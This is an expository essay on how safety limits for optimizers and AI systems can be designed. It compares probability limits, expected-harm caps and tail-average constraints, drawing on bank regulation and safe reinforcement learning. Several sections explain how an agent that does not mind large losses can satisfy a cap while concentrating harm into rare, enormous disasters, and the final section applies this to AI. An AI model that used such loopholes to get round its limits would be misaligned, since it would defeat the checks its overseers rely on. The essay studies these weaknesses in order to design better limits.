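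Measuring severity can even make rare events easier to find. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often random prompts make a model write at least 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They repeatedly kept the prompts that led to the longest tenth of the answers and generated variations on them. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, they estimated that one answer in 10 reaches 878 tokens, one in 100 reaches 1,719, one in 1,000 reaches 8,118, and one in about 3,000 reaches 20,000. They used 3,700 prompts; ordinary sampling with that many would have found about one answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The estimates at each stage also describe how severity is distributed, which a single yes-or-no count would not. But a computer can easily count tokens, and most harm in the world has no similar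 measure. The prompts were also artificial, so Eshra and colleagues do not present the results as rates in real use.

#### Backtesting the tail average

Banks have long argued about a similar problem in backtesting their risk forecasts, which means comparing them with what later happened. Backtesting value at risk mostly involves counting how often losses exceed it, which at the 99% level should be two or three times in 250 trading days. The tail average, which is the average loss in the worst cases, also depends on the size of those few losses.

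Much of the argument concerns elicitability. A measure is elicitable if there is a scoring rule under which the true value always gets the best expected score. Squared error is such a rule for the mean, and value at risk has one too. The tail average has none, as an example shows in which the tail is the worst half of cases. Portfolio A always loses 2. Portfolio B loses 4 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. Both have a tail average of 2, so a valid scoring rule would make 2 the best forecast for each. Then 2 would have to be the best forecast when a coin toss decides between the portfolios, because each forecast's expected score is the average of its expected scores for A and B. But the true tail average in that case is 2.5.

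*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) therefore says that backtests based on such scores cannot work for the tail average. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) reply in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* that elicitability matters for ranking forecasts, not for testing whether one forecast is correct. They also give scoring rules that work if the bank reports value at risk and the tail average together. In their simulations of 250 days, a good model clearly passed a conventional test of the tail average 94% of the time and a test of value at risk 89% of the time. But the simulated returns were normally distributed, so extreme losses were rarer than in most markets.

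Armstrong and Brigo (2017) summarized the disagreement, which was still going on, in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, offer a practical way around it by replacing the tail average with four percentiles of the loss distribution and backtesting each as a value at risk. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) develops a test from this idea.

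The same approach would work for AI systems, because anyone who can check how often harm exceeds one threshold can do the same for several, until the events become too rare to count. The difficulty of estimating severity is therefore a good reason not to rely on a precise average, but it does not justify ignoring severity. Where there is no usable estimate, a designer can still assume the worst, as Buhl and colleagues did in their debate safety case.

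### Ignoring very small probabilities

Some philosophers think that people may ignore sufficiently small probabilities no matter what is at stake. Bradley Monton defends this view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Someone who maximizes expected utility should hand their wallet to a stranger who promises a large enough reward, however unlikely the promise is to be true. Monton thinks this is absurd and proposes treating very small probabilities as zero. He considers the cutoff partly a matter of personal judgment and puts his own at about one in 2 quadrillion. In the 18th century, the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day.

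If ε is below the cutoff, a designer might also be able to ignore the size of the losses within ε. This is an inference, because Monton discusses how people should make decisions, not how to limit the harm from a machine. It also assumes that designers may ignore risks to other people as freely as risks to themselves, and it requires a very small ε. A limit of one in a million is 2 billion times Monton's cutoff. It is below Buffon's, but AI systems act very often. At that rate, a model that answers 2 billion queries a day would give about 2,000 harmful answers daily.

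The verdict can also depend on how finely someone divides the outcomes. Suppose the city's power grid has a 0.001 chance of a large outage on a given day, and the designer ignores anything less likely than one in a million. The designer then has to consider the outage. But if the designer lists outages by starting minute and by which of 100 districts they start in, there are 144,000 possible outages with an average probability of about 7 in a billion. If they are about equally likely, the designer ignores all of them, although the grid hasn't changed.

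A variant called tail discounting avoids this problem. It ranks all outcomes from best to worst and ignores those at each end, up to a fixed total probability, so dividing an outcome into smaller parts makes no difference. This is the form of the view closest to a probability limit, because ignoring the worst outcomes, with total probability ε, leaves the value at risk as the largest loss that still counts.

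Petra Kosonen objects in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* (2024) that someone who ignores small probabilities can end up paying for nothing. In a simplified example, a person ignores chances of one in 1,000 or less and otherwise maximizes expected money. They own a ticket that gives them a one in 500 chance of $1 million if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, their chance of winning is one in 1,000, so they consider the ticket worthless and pay $10 to exchange it for one that pays $1,000 on heads. If the coin lands heads, the first ticket is worth $2,000 to them, and they pay another $10 to get it back. They have spent $20 to own the ticket they started with. If the coin lands tails, both tickets are worthless and they have lost $10. Kosonen considers several ways to avoid such losses and concludes that the problem undermines the view.

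A guardrail that checks each action can be inconsistent in a similar way. It might approve a plan that does harm only in a one-in-a-million situation, then block the harmful action when that situation occurs. The second check is useful, as it is in the election-day example.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that the alternatives have problems too. In their example, you are certain to live for one more year, and someone offers you a series of trades. Each trade makes the possible extra life ten times longer but reduces the probability of getting it by 0.1%. Every trade looks like an improvement, but after 20,000 of them you have only about a 2 in a billion chance of living any longer. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it recommends every trade, and therefore the whole series. They call a theory timid if it rejects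 some trade, because it then gives up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

A probability limit is timid about harm, meaning that it can reject a policy for a slightly higher probability of failure even when its failures are far less severe. In the power grid example, the limit accepts policy B, which fails with probability 0.001 and cuts off 4 million home-hours of power each time. It rejects a policy that fails with probability 0.0011 and cuts off 20,000 home-hours, even though that policy does less than a hundredth of the expected damage. An expected-harm limit with no maximum is reckless, because it can block an ordinary action over a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a sufficiently enormous loss. Designers have good reason to avoid this, but they can do so by capping the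 harm that counts, without treating every failure above ℓ as equally bad.

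## Limits on expected harm and on the average of the worst cases

A designer with even rough figures for severity can build them into the limit. One way is to cap expected harm, which is the probability of each failure times the damage it does, summed over all scenarios. Another is to cap the average damage over a stated worst fraction of cases. Both limits depend on how severe the failures are, but each leaves a large gap when used alone.

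### Capping expected harm

Let h(s) be the harm that failing causes in scenario s, and let B be the cap. The optimizer's problem from the selection rule then becomes:

maximize Σ p(s)·g(s)·x(s), subject to Σ p(s)·h(s)·x(s) ≤ B.

Failing throughout scenario s still adds p(s)·g(s) to the expected reward, but it now uses p(s)·h(s) of the allowance. The reward per unit of allowance is therefore g(s)/h(s), and the optimizer fails first in the scenarios where it gains the most reward per unit of harm. Basak and Shapiro's cap on expected loss is a limit of this kind, except that it weights losses by market prices.

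In the five-scenario example, the ratio is 0.5 in A and B, 0.08 in C, 0.02 in D and 0.001 in E. Scenario E ranked first under the probability limit but ranks last here. Suppose the cap is 5 units, a little more than the 4.25 that evenly spread failures would cause. The optimizer always fails in A and B, which uses 2.2 units, and fails 56% of the time in C, which uses the other 2.8. It never fails in D or E. Its expected gain is 1.32, but it now causes harm with probability 0.986.

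Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm. If 2 units means a few flickering lights, a city might accept that almost every day to avoid any risk of a blackout. It probably would not if 2 units means a leaked medical record. Capping expected harm alone also relies heavily on accurate severity figures. If a failure in A actually did 200 units of harm instead of 2, this policy would cause 190 units of expected harm in A alone, while a policy that failed at most 1% of the time would cause at most 2 there.

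### The average of the worst cases

The tail average at level ε is the average loss over the worst fraction ε of cases. Suppose six days are equally likely, with power outages of 0, 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12 thousand home-hours. The worst third is the last two days, so the tail average at ε = 1/3 is (6 + 12)/2 = 9 thousand home-hours.

If the boundary falls inside a scenario, only part of that scenario counts. The worst 5/12 of cases covers two and a half days, so the tail average is (12 + 6 + 1.5)/2.5 = 7.8. Sarykalin and colleagues point out that, contrary to popular belief, the tail average is therefore not always the average of the losses above the value at risk.

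A formula from Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, gives the same number without any sorting:

tail average = the minimum over c of { c + (1/ε)·E[max(L − c, 0)] }.

For the six days and ε = 1/3, the expression in braces equals 11 at c = 0, 10 at c = 1, 9 for every c from 3 to 6, and 12 at c = 12. The minimum is 9, as before. The expression is never lower than the tail average, because it includes the excess over c in every case, even those outside the worst ε. The two are equal when c is the value at risk (3 in this example), because every loss above c is then among the worst ε of cases, and none of those worst cases has a loss below c.

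The formula makes the limit much easier to compute with. To keep the tail average at or below a cap K, a planner only has to find a c that makes the expression at most K. With a finite list of scenarios, this becomes a set of simple inequalities with one extra variable per scenario. If losses are linear in the planner's decisions, the inequalities are linear too, and standard software can handle very large problems. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the method to finite lists of scenarios. Under a probability limit, the planner must instead choose the scenarios in which losses may exceed the threshold, which is usually much harder to compute.

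The tail average also favors diversification, which a probability limit can rule out. Suppose two bonds each have an independent 0.9% chance of defaulting, and a bond that defaults pays nothing. A 1% limit on the probability of any loss allows an investor to put everything into one bond but not to put half into each, because the chance of at least one default is 1.8%. But splitting the money lowers the average loss in the worst 1% of cases from 90% of the investment to about 50%.

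A low tail average implies a low value at risk, because the average of the worst cases is at least the loss at their boundary. So if the average of the worst ε of cases is at most K, the probability of a loss above K is at most ε. This bound does not cover smaller losses. In the five-scenario example, if the designer caps the average of the worst 1% at 500, the optimizer can fail every time in A, B and C. Scenario C does exactly 500 units of harm and fills the worst 1% by itself, so the failures in A and B do not count toward the limit. The expected gain is 1.5, the expected harm is 7.2, and the probability of harm is 0.99.

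### Adding a probability limit

When the probability of harm is at most ε and there is no damage without harm, the two severity limits become the same limit. All the damage then falls within the worst ε of cases. The rest of that fraction, if any, consists of cases with no damage, so:

tail average at level ε = expected harm / ε.

Without the probability limit, the tail average can be smaller than the expected cost divided by ε, but not larger. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) proves this bound for costs that are never negative, with equality when all of the cost lies in the worst fraction ε of outcomes. For the policy that always fails in A, B and C, the bound is 720 but the tail average is 500, because 2.2 of the 7.2 units of expected harm fall outside the worst 1%.

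With a probability limit of 0.01, capping expected harm at 5 is therefore the same as capping the tail average at 500. Under these two limits, the optimizer fails everywhere in C and nowhere else.

| Limit | Where the optimizer fails | P(harm) | Expected gain | Expected harm | Average of worst 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(harm) ≤ 0.01 | D and E | 0.01 | 0.76 | 418 | 41,800 |
| Expected harm ≤ 5 | A, B and 56% of C | 0.986 | 1.32 | 5 | 284 |
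| Average of worst 1% ≤ 500 | A, B and C | 0.99 | 1.50 | 7.2 | 500 |
| P(harm) ≤ 0.01 and expected harm ≤ 5 | C | 0.01 | 0.40 | 5 | 500 |

Compared with the probability limit alone, the combination reduces the optimizer's gain by nearly half and the expected harm by about 99%. The optimizer still gains about 18 times as much as it would from spreading its failures evenly, and does only slightly more harm.

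The selection rule now has two penalties, λ for failing at all and μ for each unit of harm, so the optimizer fails where g(s) is greater than λ + μ·h(s). In the example, λ = 10 and μ = 0.05 give the right answer. Failing in C gains 40, which is more than the total penalty of 10 + 25 = 35. In A and B, the gain is less than λ alone, and in D and E, the penalty for harm is too large.

A limit on severity and a limit on probability cannot replace each other without forbidding much that the designer was willing to accept. The least harmful failure in the example does 2 units of harm, so an expected-harm cap of 0.02 guarantees that harm occurs at most 1% of the time. But under that cap the optimizer could gain no more than 0.01, a fortieth of what the two limits together allow. Tightening the cap on the tail average has the same effect, since it would have to be just below 2.

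For the city's power grid, capping the average of the worst 0.1% of days at 100,000 home-hours would rule out policy B, which causes very large outages. It would still allow policy C, which concentrates its outages on election days, unless the measure of harm gave more weight to outages on those days.

### The change in bank regulation

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, has replaced value at risk with the average of the worst losses as the basis for capital requirements for trading. According to *Revised market risk framework* (2017), a summary from the Financial Stability Institute, weaknesses in the old rules left banks' trading positions materially undercapitalized before the financial crisis.

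The Basel Committee (2012) proposed a move to expected shortfall, its name for the tail average, because it better captures "tail risk". The Basel Committee (2016) adopted the change, which it said would help banks keep enough capital during significant market stress. *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, the Committee's standard that replaced the 2016 version, kept expected shortfall for banks that use their own risk models. In a plain-language summary, the Committee explains that expected shortfall makes up for the shortcomings of value at risk in capturing extreme losses.

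This is a useful precedent, but it concerns how much capital a bank must hold against its losses, not which losses it may risk. The Committee's reasons also don't show how much the choice of measure affects an optimizer's results. Sarykalin and colleagues report two direct comparisons. In a credit portfolio with 20,000 simulated scenarios, minimizing value at risk led to an average loss in the worst 1% of cases about 16% higher than minimizing that tail average did. In their own test with ten bonds and 1,000 scenarios, minimizing value at risk made the tail average 13% higher but value at risk 77% lower, so a planner that looked only at value at risk would have seen only the improvement.

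Which measure people prefer may depend on whether they bear the losses. Sarykalin and colleagues suggest that a trader may prefer value at risk because the trader does not pay for a huge loss and can find another job if fired. The company's owner has to cover the loss and will probably prefer the tail average. Even the tail average can fail to restrain an agent that does not mind large losses.

### Tests in reinforcement learning

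In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a separate score, called the cost, for unwanted behavior such as driving into a hazard. Most methods require the average cost per episode (one complete attempt at the task) to stay below a set limit. This is a limit on expected harm, so experiments with these methods test how much harm remains in the worst cases.

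Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, gave simulated robots a budget of 25 cost units per episode. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten most costly. A policy counted as tail-safe if that average was also at most 25. Their example of the difference is a policy that has no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within the budget, but its tail average is 100. (This is the identity above, with ε = 0.1.)

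They first tested five standard methods on three navigation tasks, in which a robot has to reach a target without touching hazards. The tail averages ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. But the average cost also exceeded the budget in eight of the nine combinations of method and task. The exception had an average cost of 19 and a tail average of 139, and it earned a reward of only 2.9 on a task where the best methods earned more than 25.

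A later test, in which the robot has to push an object, gives a clearer case. One method had an average cost of about 20 and a tail average, taken over the worst tenth of episodes, of 204. This tail average cannot be more than ten times the overall average, so practically all of the cost must have come from those episodes.

#### When the tail can be controlled

Tetteh and Fleming then tried stronger constraints on two of the navigation tasks, in 38 training runs. Some policies learned to recognize situations from which they could no longer stay safe. Others received a running count of their remaining budget. In a third group, the penalty for cost rose when the worst recent episodes were bad, and in a fourth, the program predicted the distribution of future costs for each action. Stricter penalties drove the reward toward zero, but the tail average stayed above about 130 on one task and between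 200 and 420 on the other. None of the 17 policies they later evaluated on the first task was tail-safe.

The results were different in four tasks where simulated robots had to run without breaking a speed limit. A method that penalizes predicted tail costs was tail-safe in every training run on three of these tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. On HalfCheetah, it had a tail average of zero and a reward of 2,868, compared with 597 and 3,255 for a standard method. No method was tail-safe in the four navigation tasks of the same comparison.

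Success did not depend on penalizing the tail, however. A version of the method that penalized average cost instead was also tail-safe on the two running tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tested it. A standard method was tail-safe on these tasks too when they trained it with an average-cost target of 10 or 5 instead of 25, although they trained it only once per setting. Keswani and colleagues prove an inequality that helps explain why this can work. If the average cost is at most 2.5, the average of the worst tenth cannot exceed 25. A strict enough limit on the average is therefore always enough to keep the tail safe, provided a policy can meet it and still do its job.

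The navigation tasks seem to fail that condition. On HalfCheetah, every episode in one test of 200 stayed within the budget, and the typical reward was high. In one navigation task, episodes within the budget earned almost nothing. In another, some episodes within the budget earned a high reward, but these made up only 7% of all episodes. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that they could control the tail only where a policy could reliably produce episodes that were both safe and rewarding. They present this as a pattern and not a proven cause, since all the successes were in running tasks and all the failures in navigation. Most of the results also come from three training runs, with only ten episodes in each tail average.

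They also varied the number of hazards in one navigation task. With one hazard, 90% of episodes stayed within the budget and the tail average was 40.9. With two hazards, 94% stayed within it, but the tail average was 116.2. The six episodes out of 100 that exceeded the budget must have averaged at least 177 units, about seven times the budget. Under an 8% limit on the probability of exceeding the budget, the policy with the much worse tail would pass and the other would fail. These were single training runs in slightly different environments, and the two-hazard policy earned no reward, so the comparison only illustrates the severity gap.

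Keswani and colleagues trained policies with a penalty on the tail average, and these policies had the lowest average cost in seven of ten tasks. But in their main tests, they defined the tail as the worst half of episodes and reported only average costs. The results are evidence that a tail penalty can reduce average cost, but they don't show the cost of the worst episodes.

### Why rare failures are hard to learn from

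A learning program can reduce only the failures it can detect in its data, and a strict limit makes them rare. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) divide the variance of an estimate by the square of the quantity being estimated. If the program counts failures in N episodes and the true failure probability is p, this relative variance is proportional to 1/(pN). With 1,000 episodes and a failure probability of 2%, the program records about 20 failures and its estimate is typically off by about 22%. If the probability is one in 100,000, about 99% of 1,000-episode batches contain no failure. Nearly all the others contain one, which makes failures look 100 times as common as they are.

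A tail average has a similar problem, because it uses only the worst fraction ε of the episodes. A stricter level again leaves less data, and the relative variance is proportional to 1/(εN). This is a disadvantage of the tail average as a training signal, even when it is the right quantity to limit.

Tangri and Calliess avoid the problem with Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large loss using only the mean and variance. If the loss has mean m and standard deviation σ, and the harm threshold ℓ is above m, the probability of a loss above ℓ is at most ε whenever:

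(1/ε − 1)·σ² ≤ (ℓ − m)².

Every episode with some cost helps to estimate the mean and variance, so the signal does not weaken as ε shrinks. However, the safety margin has to be wide. The mean has to be at least seven standard deviations below the threshold for ε = 0.02, and at least 1,000 for ε = one in a million.

They tested this on a walking robot with a limited battery (EcoAnt), a robot that avoids hazards (PointGoal) and a small grid of icy tiles (IcyLake). The limit on the probability of exceeding the cost threshold was 0.02, and they trained each method 30 times per environment. These are the results for three versions of one general training approach, measured over the second half of training:

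| Environment | Signal for the limit | Failure probability | Runs that met the limit | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EcoAnt | Count of failures | 0.030 | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | Tail average | 0.038 | 0% | 123 |
| EcoAnt | Mean and variance | 0.002 | 100% | 81 |
| PointGoal | Count of failures | 0.060 | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | Tail average | 0.015 | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | Mean and variance | 0.011 | 87% | 4.0 |
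| IcyLake | Count of failures | 0.041 | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | Tail average | 0.020 | 53% | 0.93 |
| IcyLake | Mean and variance | 0.016 | 87% | 0.67 |

The method based on the mean and variance was the most reliable, or tied for most reliable, in every environment, but it earned the least reward of the three. Some of its advantage in reliability must come from caution rather than a steadier signal, since it used only a tenth of the permitted failure probability on EcoAnt.

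The Cantelli condition is meant to limit probability, but it also limits severity. Very large losses increase the variance, so a policy cannot meet the condition by failing rarely but enormously. Tangri and Calliess note that any policy that meets it has a tail average of at most ℓ. The trained policies did not quite meet it in EcoAnt and PointGoal, where their mean costs were typically 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations below the threshold, respectively, instead of seven. They still kept to the 2% limit, but the guarantee on the tail average did not apply to them.

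In the same two environments, assuming that costs follow a normal distribution would greatly understate the tail. Under that assumption, these policies would have exceeded the threshold about once in a billion episodes in EcoAnt and once in ten million in PointGoal. The actual rates were about 2 million times higher in EcoAnt and 30,000 times higher in PointGoal.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead try to get more information out of the few extreme episodes. They point out that extreme costs become even rarer as training succeeds, so a safer policy produces less evidence about its remaining failures. Their method fits a curve designed for extreme values to the costs above the average. It also replays rare events more often during training and reuses data from earlier versions of the policy, weighted to correct for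 the change in behavior.

Gao and colleagues trained each method six times with a cost threshold of 25. Their policies stayed within the threshold and earned rewards competitive with those of other methods. On one task, their method still worked when it fitted the curve to only ten samples. They describe the result as zero constraint violations, but their training curves show average costs, which can stay below 25 even if a few episodes go far above it.

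## Agents that do not mind large losses

Some traders do not have to pay for the large losses they cause. Armstrong and Brigo proved that, in many standard models of financial markets, a cap on the tail average does not reduce the utility such a trader can reach.

Armstrong and Brigo's result covers any agent whose dislike of loss grows more slowly than the loss. Specifically, for large enough losses, the disutility must stay below some constant times the loss raised to a power less than 1. If the disutility is the square root of the loss, for example, a loss 100 times larger feels only ten times as bad. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed a similar pattern in people, who tend to avoid risk when they are winning and seek it when they are losing. Limited liability is an extreme case, because beyond some point a larger loss makes no difference to the agent. Armstrong and Brigo point out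 that this need not be irrational, since a trader may care about their own pay and not about the portfolio.

The theorem also assumes that the market is complete, as in Basak and Shapiro's model, and that the agent can trade in any quantity and divide scenarios as finely as it likes. The state price (the cost of a dollar in a scenario, per unit of probability) has no upper bound, and the cap applies once, at the end of the period. Under these conditions, the agent can get as close as it likes to the maximum of its utility function, with or without the cap. If the function has no maximum, the agent can reach any level of utility.

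### A payoff with two levels

The proof uses a very simple position, which pays a fixed amount k in ordinary scenarios and loses a fortune in a disaster of probability q. Suppose the worst fraction ε of cases must average at least m. The position meets this cap exactly if its payoff in the disaster is:

[ε·m − (ε − q)·k] / q.

Suppose the worst 1% of cases must average at least −10, and the ordinary payoff is 5. If the disaster has a probability of 1 in 10,000, its payoff can be as low as (−0.1 − 0.0495)/0.0001 = −1,495, because the other 99% of that tail consists of ordinary outcomes that pay 5 and bring the average up to −10. The last column below shows the agent's disutility from the disaster, which is the disaster's probability times the square root of the loss.

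| Probability of disaster | Payoff in the disaster | Average of worst 1% | Expected loss from the disaster | Agent's weighted disutility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1,495 | −10 | 0.15 | 0.0039 |
| 1 in a million | −149,995 | −10 | 0.15 | 0.0004 |
| 1 in 100 million | −14,999,995 | −10 | 0.15 | 0.00004 |

As the disaster becomes rarer and larger, the agent minds it less, although the tail average doesn't change. The agent can also raise the ordinary payoff from 5 to a million, in which case the cap allows a one-in-a-million loss of about 10 billion. Weighted by its probability, this loss has a disutility of only 0.1, while the ordinary payoff is worth 1,000 to an agent that also values gains by their square root.

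The agent still has to pay for the position, which is where the state price comes in. Selling a promise to pay out in the disaster raises money, and more of it if the state price there is high. Let ξ̄ be the average state price across the disaster scenarios. Ignoring interest, the whole position costs:

k − ε·(k − m)·ξ̄.

With an ordinary payoff of 5, the position costs 5 − 0.15·ξ̄, so it is free once ξ̄ reaches 33.3. When ξ̄ exceeds 1/ε, which is 100 here, each increase in the ordinary payoff makes the position cheaper, because the larger disaster that the cap then allows raises more money than the increase costs. An agent with no money, or even one in debt, can then afford any ordinary payoff.

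### Whether real markets allow it

State prices have no upper bound in Basak and Shapiro's model, so the theorem applies there. But in their one-year example, scenarios with a state price above 100 have a total probability below 10⁻³¹. Across the worst scenarios, with a total probability of one in a million, the state price averages only about 6.7. At that average price, selling the disaster in the table would raise about 1 unit, and the agent would have to supply the other 4 to get an ordinary payoff of 5. The unlimited utility in the theorem relies on events so rare that nobody could assign them a meaningful probability or trust a counterparty to pay for them.

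Armstrong and Brigo acknowledge that complete markets are an idealization and that losses in practice will be very bad rather than infinitely bad. They argue that anyone who relies on a tail-average cap should explain which features of real markets make it work.

Armstrong and Brigo (2020), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, consider a trader who values expected gains and ignores losses. They prove that a tail-average cap fails to restrain this trader exactly when the market contains a position that costs nothing, has a tail average no worse than zero and might make a profit. However much the trader scales up such a position, it still costs nothing and meets the cap. The same result holds for a cap on any coherent risk measure, a class of measures that, among other properties, double when a position doubles. In a complete market, the tail-average cap fails if there is any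 chance of a state price of at least 1/ε.

They then searched for these positions among traded options on the S&P 500, using bid and ask prices from five days in February 2014. When the probabilities of future index levels came from a model fitted to past returns, the smallest tail fraction at which the cap failed ranged from below 0.01% to 0.39%. When they came from a model fitted to the option prices, it was below 0.01% every day. A cap on the average of the worst 1% would therefore have failed on all five days under either model. The simulation behind the first model was noisy, and two runs for the same day gave below 0.01% and 0.19%. The method also assumes that a trader can buy unlimited quantities without moving the price, which no real market allows.

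The cap works much better if the only available assets have normally distributed returns, because a trader can then take more or less risk but cannot concentrate losses in very unlikely outcomes. In that case, a 1% cap fails only if some portfolio offers at least 2.665 units of extra return per unit of volatility, which Armstrong and Brigo consider unrealistic over a year or less.

### How gains hide losses

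One problem with the tail average is that it lets gains offset losses. *The Interplay between Utility and Risk in Portfolio Selection* (Baggiani, Herdegen and Khan, 2025) shows this with a bond example that needs no exotic options. Suppose a bond has a 1 in 10,000 chance of default. If it defaults, it pays 50 cents less per dollar invested than a safe bond, and otherwise it pays 1 cent more. An investor borrows at the safe rate to buy it. Default makes up only 1% of the worst 1% of cases, and the investor earns the extra cent in the rest, so the average over those worst cases is a gain of 0.49 cents per dollar borrowed.

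Borrowing more therefore improves the tail average. An investor who borrows $1 million gains an average of $4,900 in the worst 1% of cases, but loses $500,000 if the bond defaults. Someone who maximizes expected wealth would borrow without limit, even without being indifferent to large losses.

An agent or a limit is sensitive to large losses if it rejects any position that might lose money once the position is scaled up enough. Baggiani and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the agent's problem has a best solution in every market without free profits if and only if the agent or the limit is sensitive in this sense. An agent that values a gain of x at xᵃ and a loss of x at −xᵇ, with both powers at most 1, is sensitive only if b is larger than a. An agent that values them at √x and −√x is therefore not sensitive. Limits on value at risk and on the tail average are not sensitive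 either, so under either limit this agent's problem has no best solution in some markets.

However, a safety limit usually counts only harm. Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, show that the tail average becomes sensitive to large losses if the positions contain no gains, while value at risk remains insensitive. If the worst 1% of cases may have an average harm of at most 10, and good outcomes count as zero instead of as negative harm, a one-in-a-million disaster can do at most 100,000 units of harm. That bound is high, but it stays the same however much the agent earns in ordinary scenarios. Designers should therefore keep benefits out of the measure of harm.

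### Trading probability for severity

Even when only harm counts, a limit on the tail average allows a proportionally larger disaster if it is less likely: one that is 1,000 times less likely can be 1,000 times larger. A cap on expected harm allows the same trade-off.

This is a defect if a harm 1,000 times larger is more than 1,000 times worse. If it is exactly 1,000 times worse, it is right for the cap to treat the two disasters alike, and an agent that chooses the rarer one does no more damage on average. But large disasters can be disproportionately bad. A city can borrow repair crews and generators from its neighbors after a small blackout, but if the blackout covers the whole region, there may be nobody to borrow from. At the extreme, a disaster that kills everyone also prevents any recovery. A designer who judges large disasters this way needs a limit that gives severity more weight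 than probability.

### Capping a risk-averse penalty

Armstrong and Brigo propose such a limit. The regulator ignores gains and gives each loss a penalty that grows faster than the loss, such as the loss raised to a power γ greater than 1. The average penalty over all scenarios must stay below a cap.

With γ = 2, the two-level payoff no longer satisfies the limit easily. The loss of 1,495 with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has an average penalty of about 224. The loss of 149,995 with a probability of one in a million has the same tail average but an average penalty of about 22,500. If the average penalty is capped at 224, a one-in-a-million loss can be at most about 15,000. A disaster 100 times rarer can therefore be at most ten times larger, so its expected loss is at most a tenth as large.

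The agent then gets less and less from making the disaster rarer, unless the state price rises fast enough to compensate. The limit works exactly when the state price raised to the power γ/(γ − 1) has a finite mean. This power is 2 for γ = 2 and 11 for γ = 1.1, so a milder penalty requires a market with less extreme prices. In markets like Basak and Shapiro's, the mean is finite for every γ above 1. By Armstrong and Brigo's formula, an agent in the one-year example with a cap of 224 could raise at most about 16 units by selling promises to pay in bad scenarios.

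The proof assumes an agent with limited liability that no finite budget could fully satisfy. If a modest budget already gave the agent nearly everything it wanted, the limit would have nothing to reduce. A trader who mildly dislikes large losses takes no more risk than this agent, so the bound covers that trader too. In the 2020 paper, Armstrong and Brigo add that in a market with finitely many assets and equal buying and selling prices, a limit of this kind fails only if the market offers a free profit with no risk of loss.

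The regulator has to choose γ, and the choice amounts to a judgment about how much worse large disasters are than small ones. Raising losses to a power also magnifies errors in the estimates of severity.

### Checking the limit continuously

Another remedy is to apply the limit throughout the period. Cuoco and colleagues found that this works for ordinary investors. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) examines whether it also works for an agent that doesn't mind large losses.

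In their model, a trader can hold a stock and a safe bond. At every moment, a risk manager calculates the tail average over the next few weeks, assuming the trader's position stays the same. The limit restrains the trader if and only if the stock's extra return per unit of volatility is below a threshold. With an interest rate of zero, a horizon of 30 trading days and a tail consisting of the worst 1% of outcomes, the threshold is about 7.7 for a tail-average limit and 6.7 for a value-at-risk limit. The stock in their example has a ratio of 0.6, so either limit would restrain the trader.

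Both limits work by capping the size of the trader's position. If the permitted tail average equals the trader's starting capital, the trader can put at most 4.7 times that capital into the stock. To create the two-level payoff by trading, the trader would need an enormous position whenever the stock was close to the disaster level shortly before the deadline, and the cap prevents that.

The size of the loss the manager permits affects the damage but not the threshold. In the example, a risk-averse manager who permits only a small loss is better off than if the trader did nothing. Once the permitted loss exceeds about 130% of the starting capital, the manager would prefer that the trader didn't trade.

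The remedy stops working if the trader can buy options, because the trader can then buy the two-level payoff directly, and its tail average is acceptable on the day of purchase. If the market later moves toward the disaster and the position approaches the limit, the trader exchanges it for a new one with a rarer and larger disaster. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the trader can choose the positions so that only a finite number of exchanges are needed. They suggest that one limit that would still work is a cap on the average risk-averse penalty at each moment.

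### How far the result applies to AI

None of these theorems is about AI, so what follows is an inference from them. An AI could resemble the limited-liability trader because of how its developers score it. If every failed task scores zero, whether the AI made a typing error or destroyed a database, the score gives it no reason to prefer the smaller failure.

Some evidence also suggests that language models value each additional unit of a good less as the quantity grows. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fitted logarithmic curves to how models value different quantities of goods, including human lives. On such a curve, the difference between 1,000 lives and a million matters only as much as the difference between one life and 1,000. A model that judged deaths this way would consider a one-in-a-million chance of 100,000 deaths about one-sixtieth as bad as a 1-in-10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths, though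 the expected number of deaths is the same.

This evidence is weak, because the researchers chose the logarithmic form and the preferences may not be stable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the context in which a model is deployed changes how it ranks countries. Developers may also be able to change an AI's attitude to risk. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), estimates of risk preferences varied nearly fourfold between model families, but training gave one open model two chosen levels of risk aversion, which carried over to choices it had not seen. If an AI reliably disliked large losses enough, Baggiani and colleagues' rule suggests the limit would not have to be the only protection against them. Relying on this would require trusting the AI's preferences, and the limit was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

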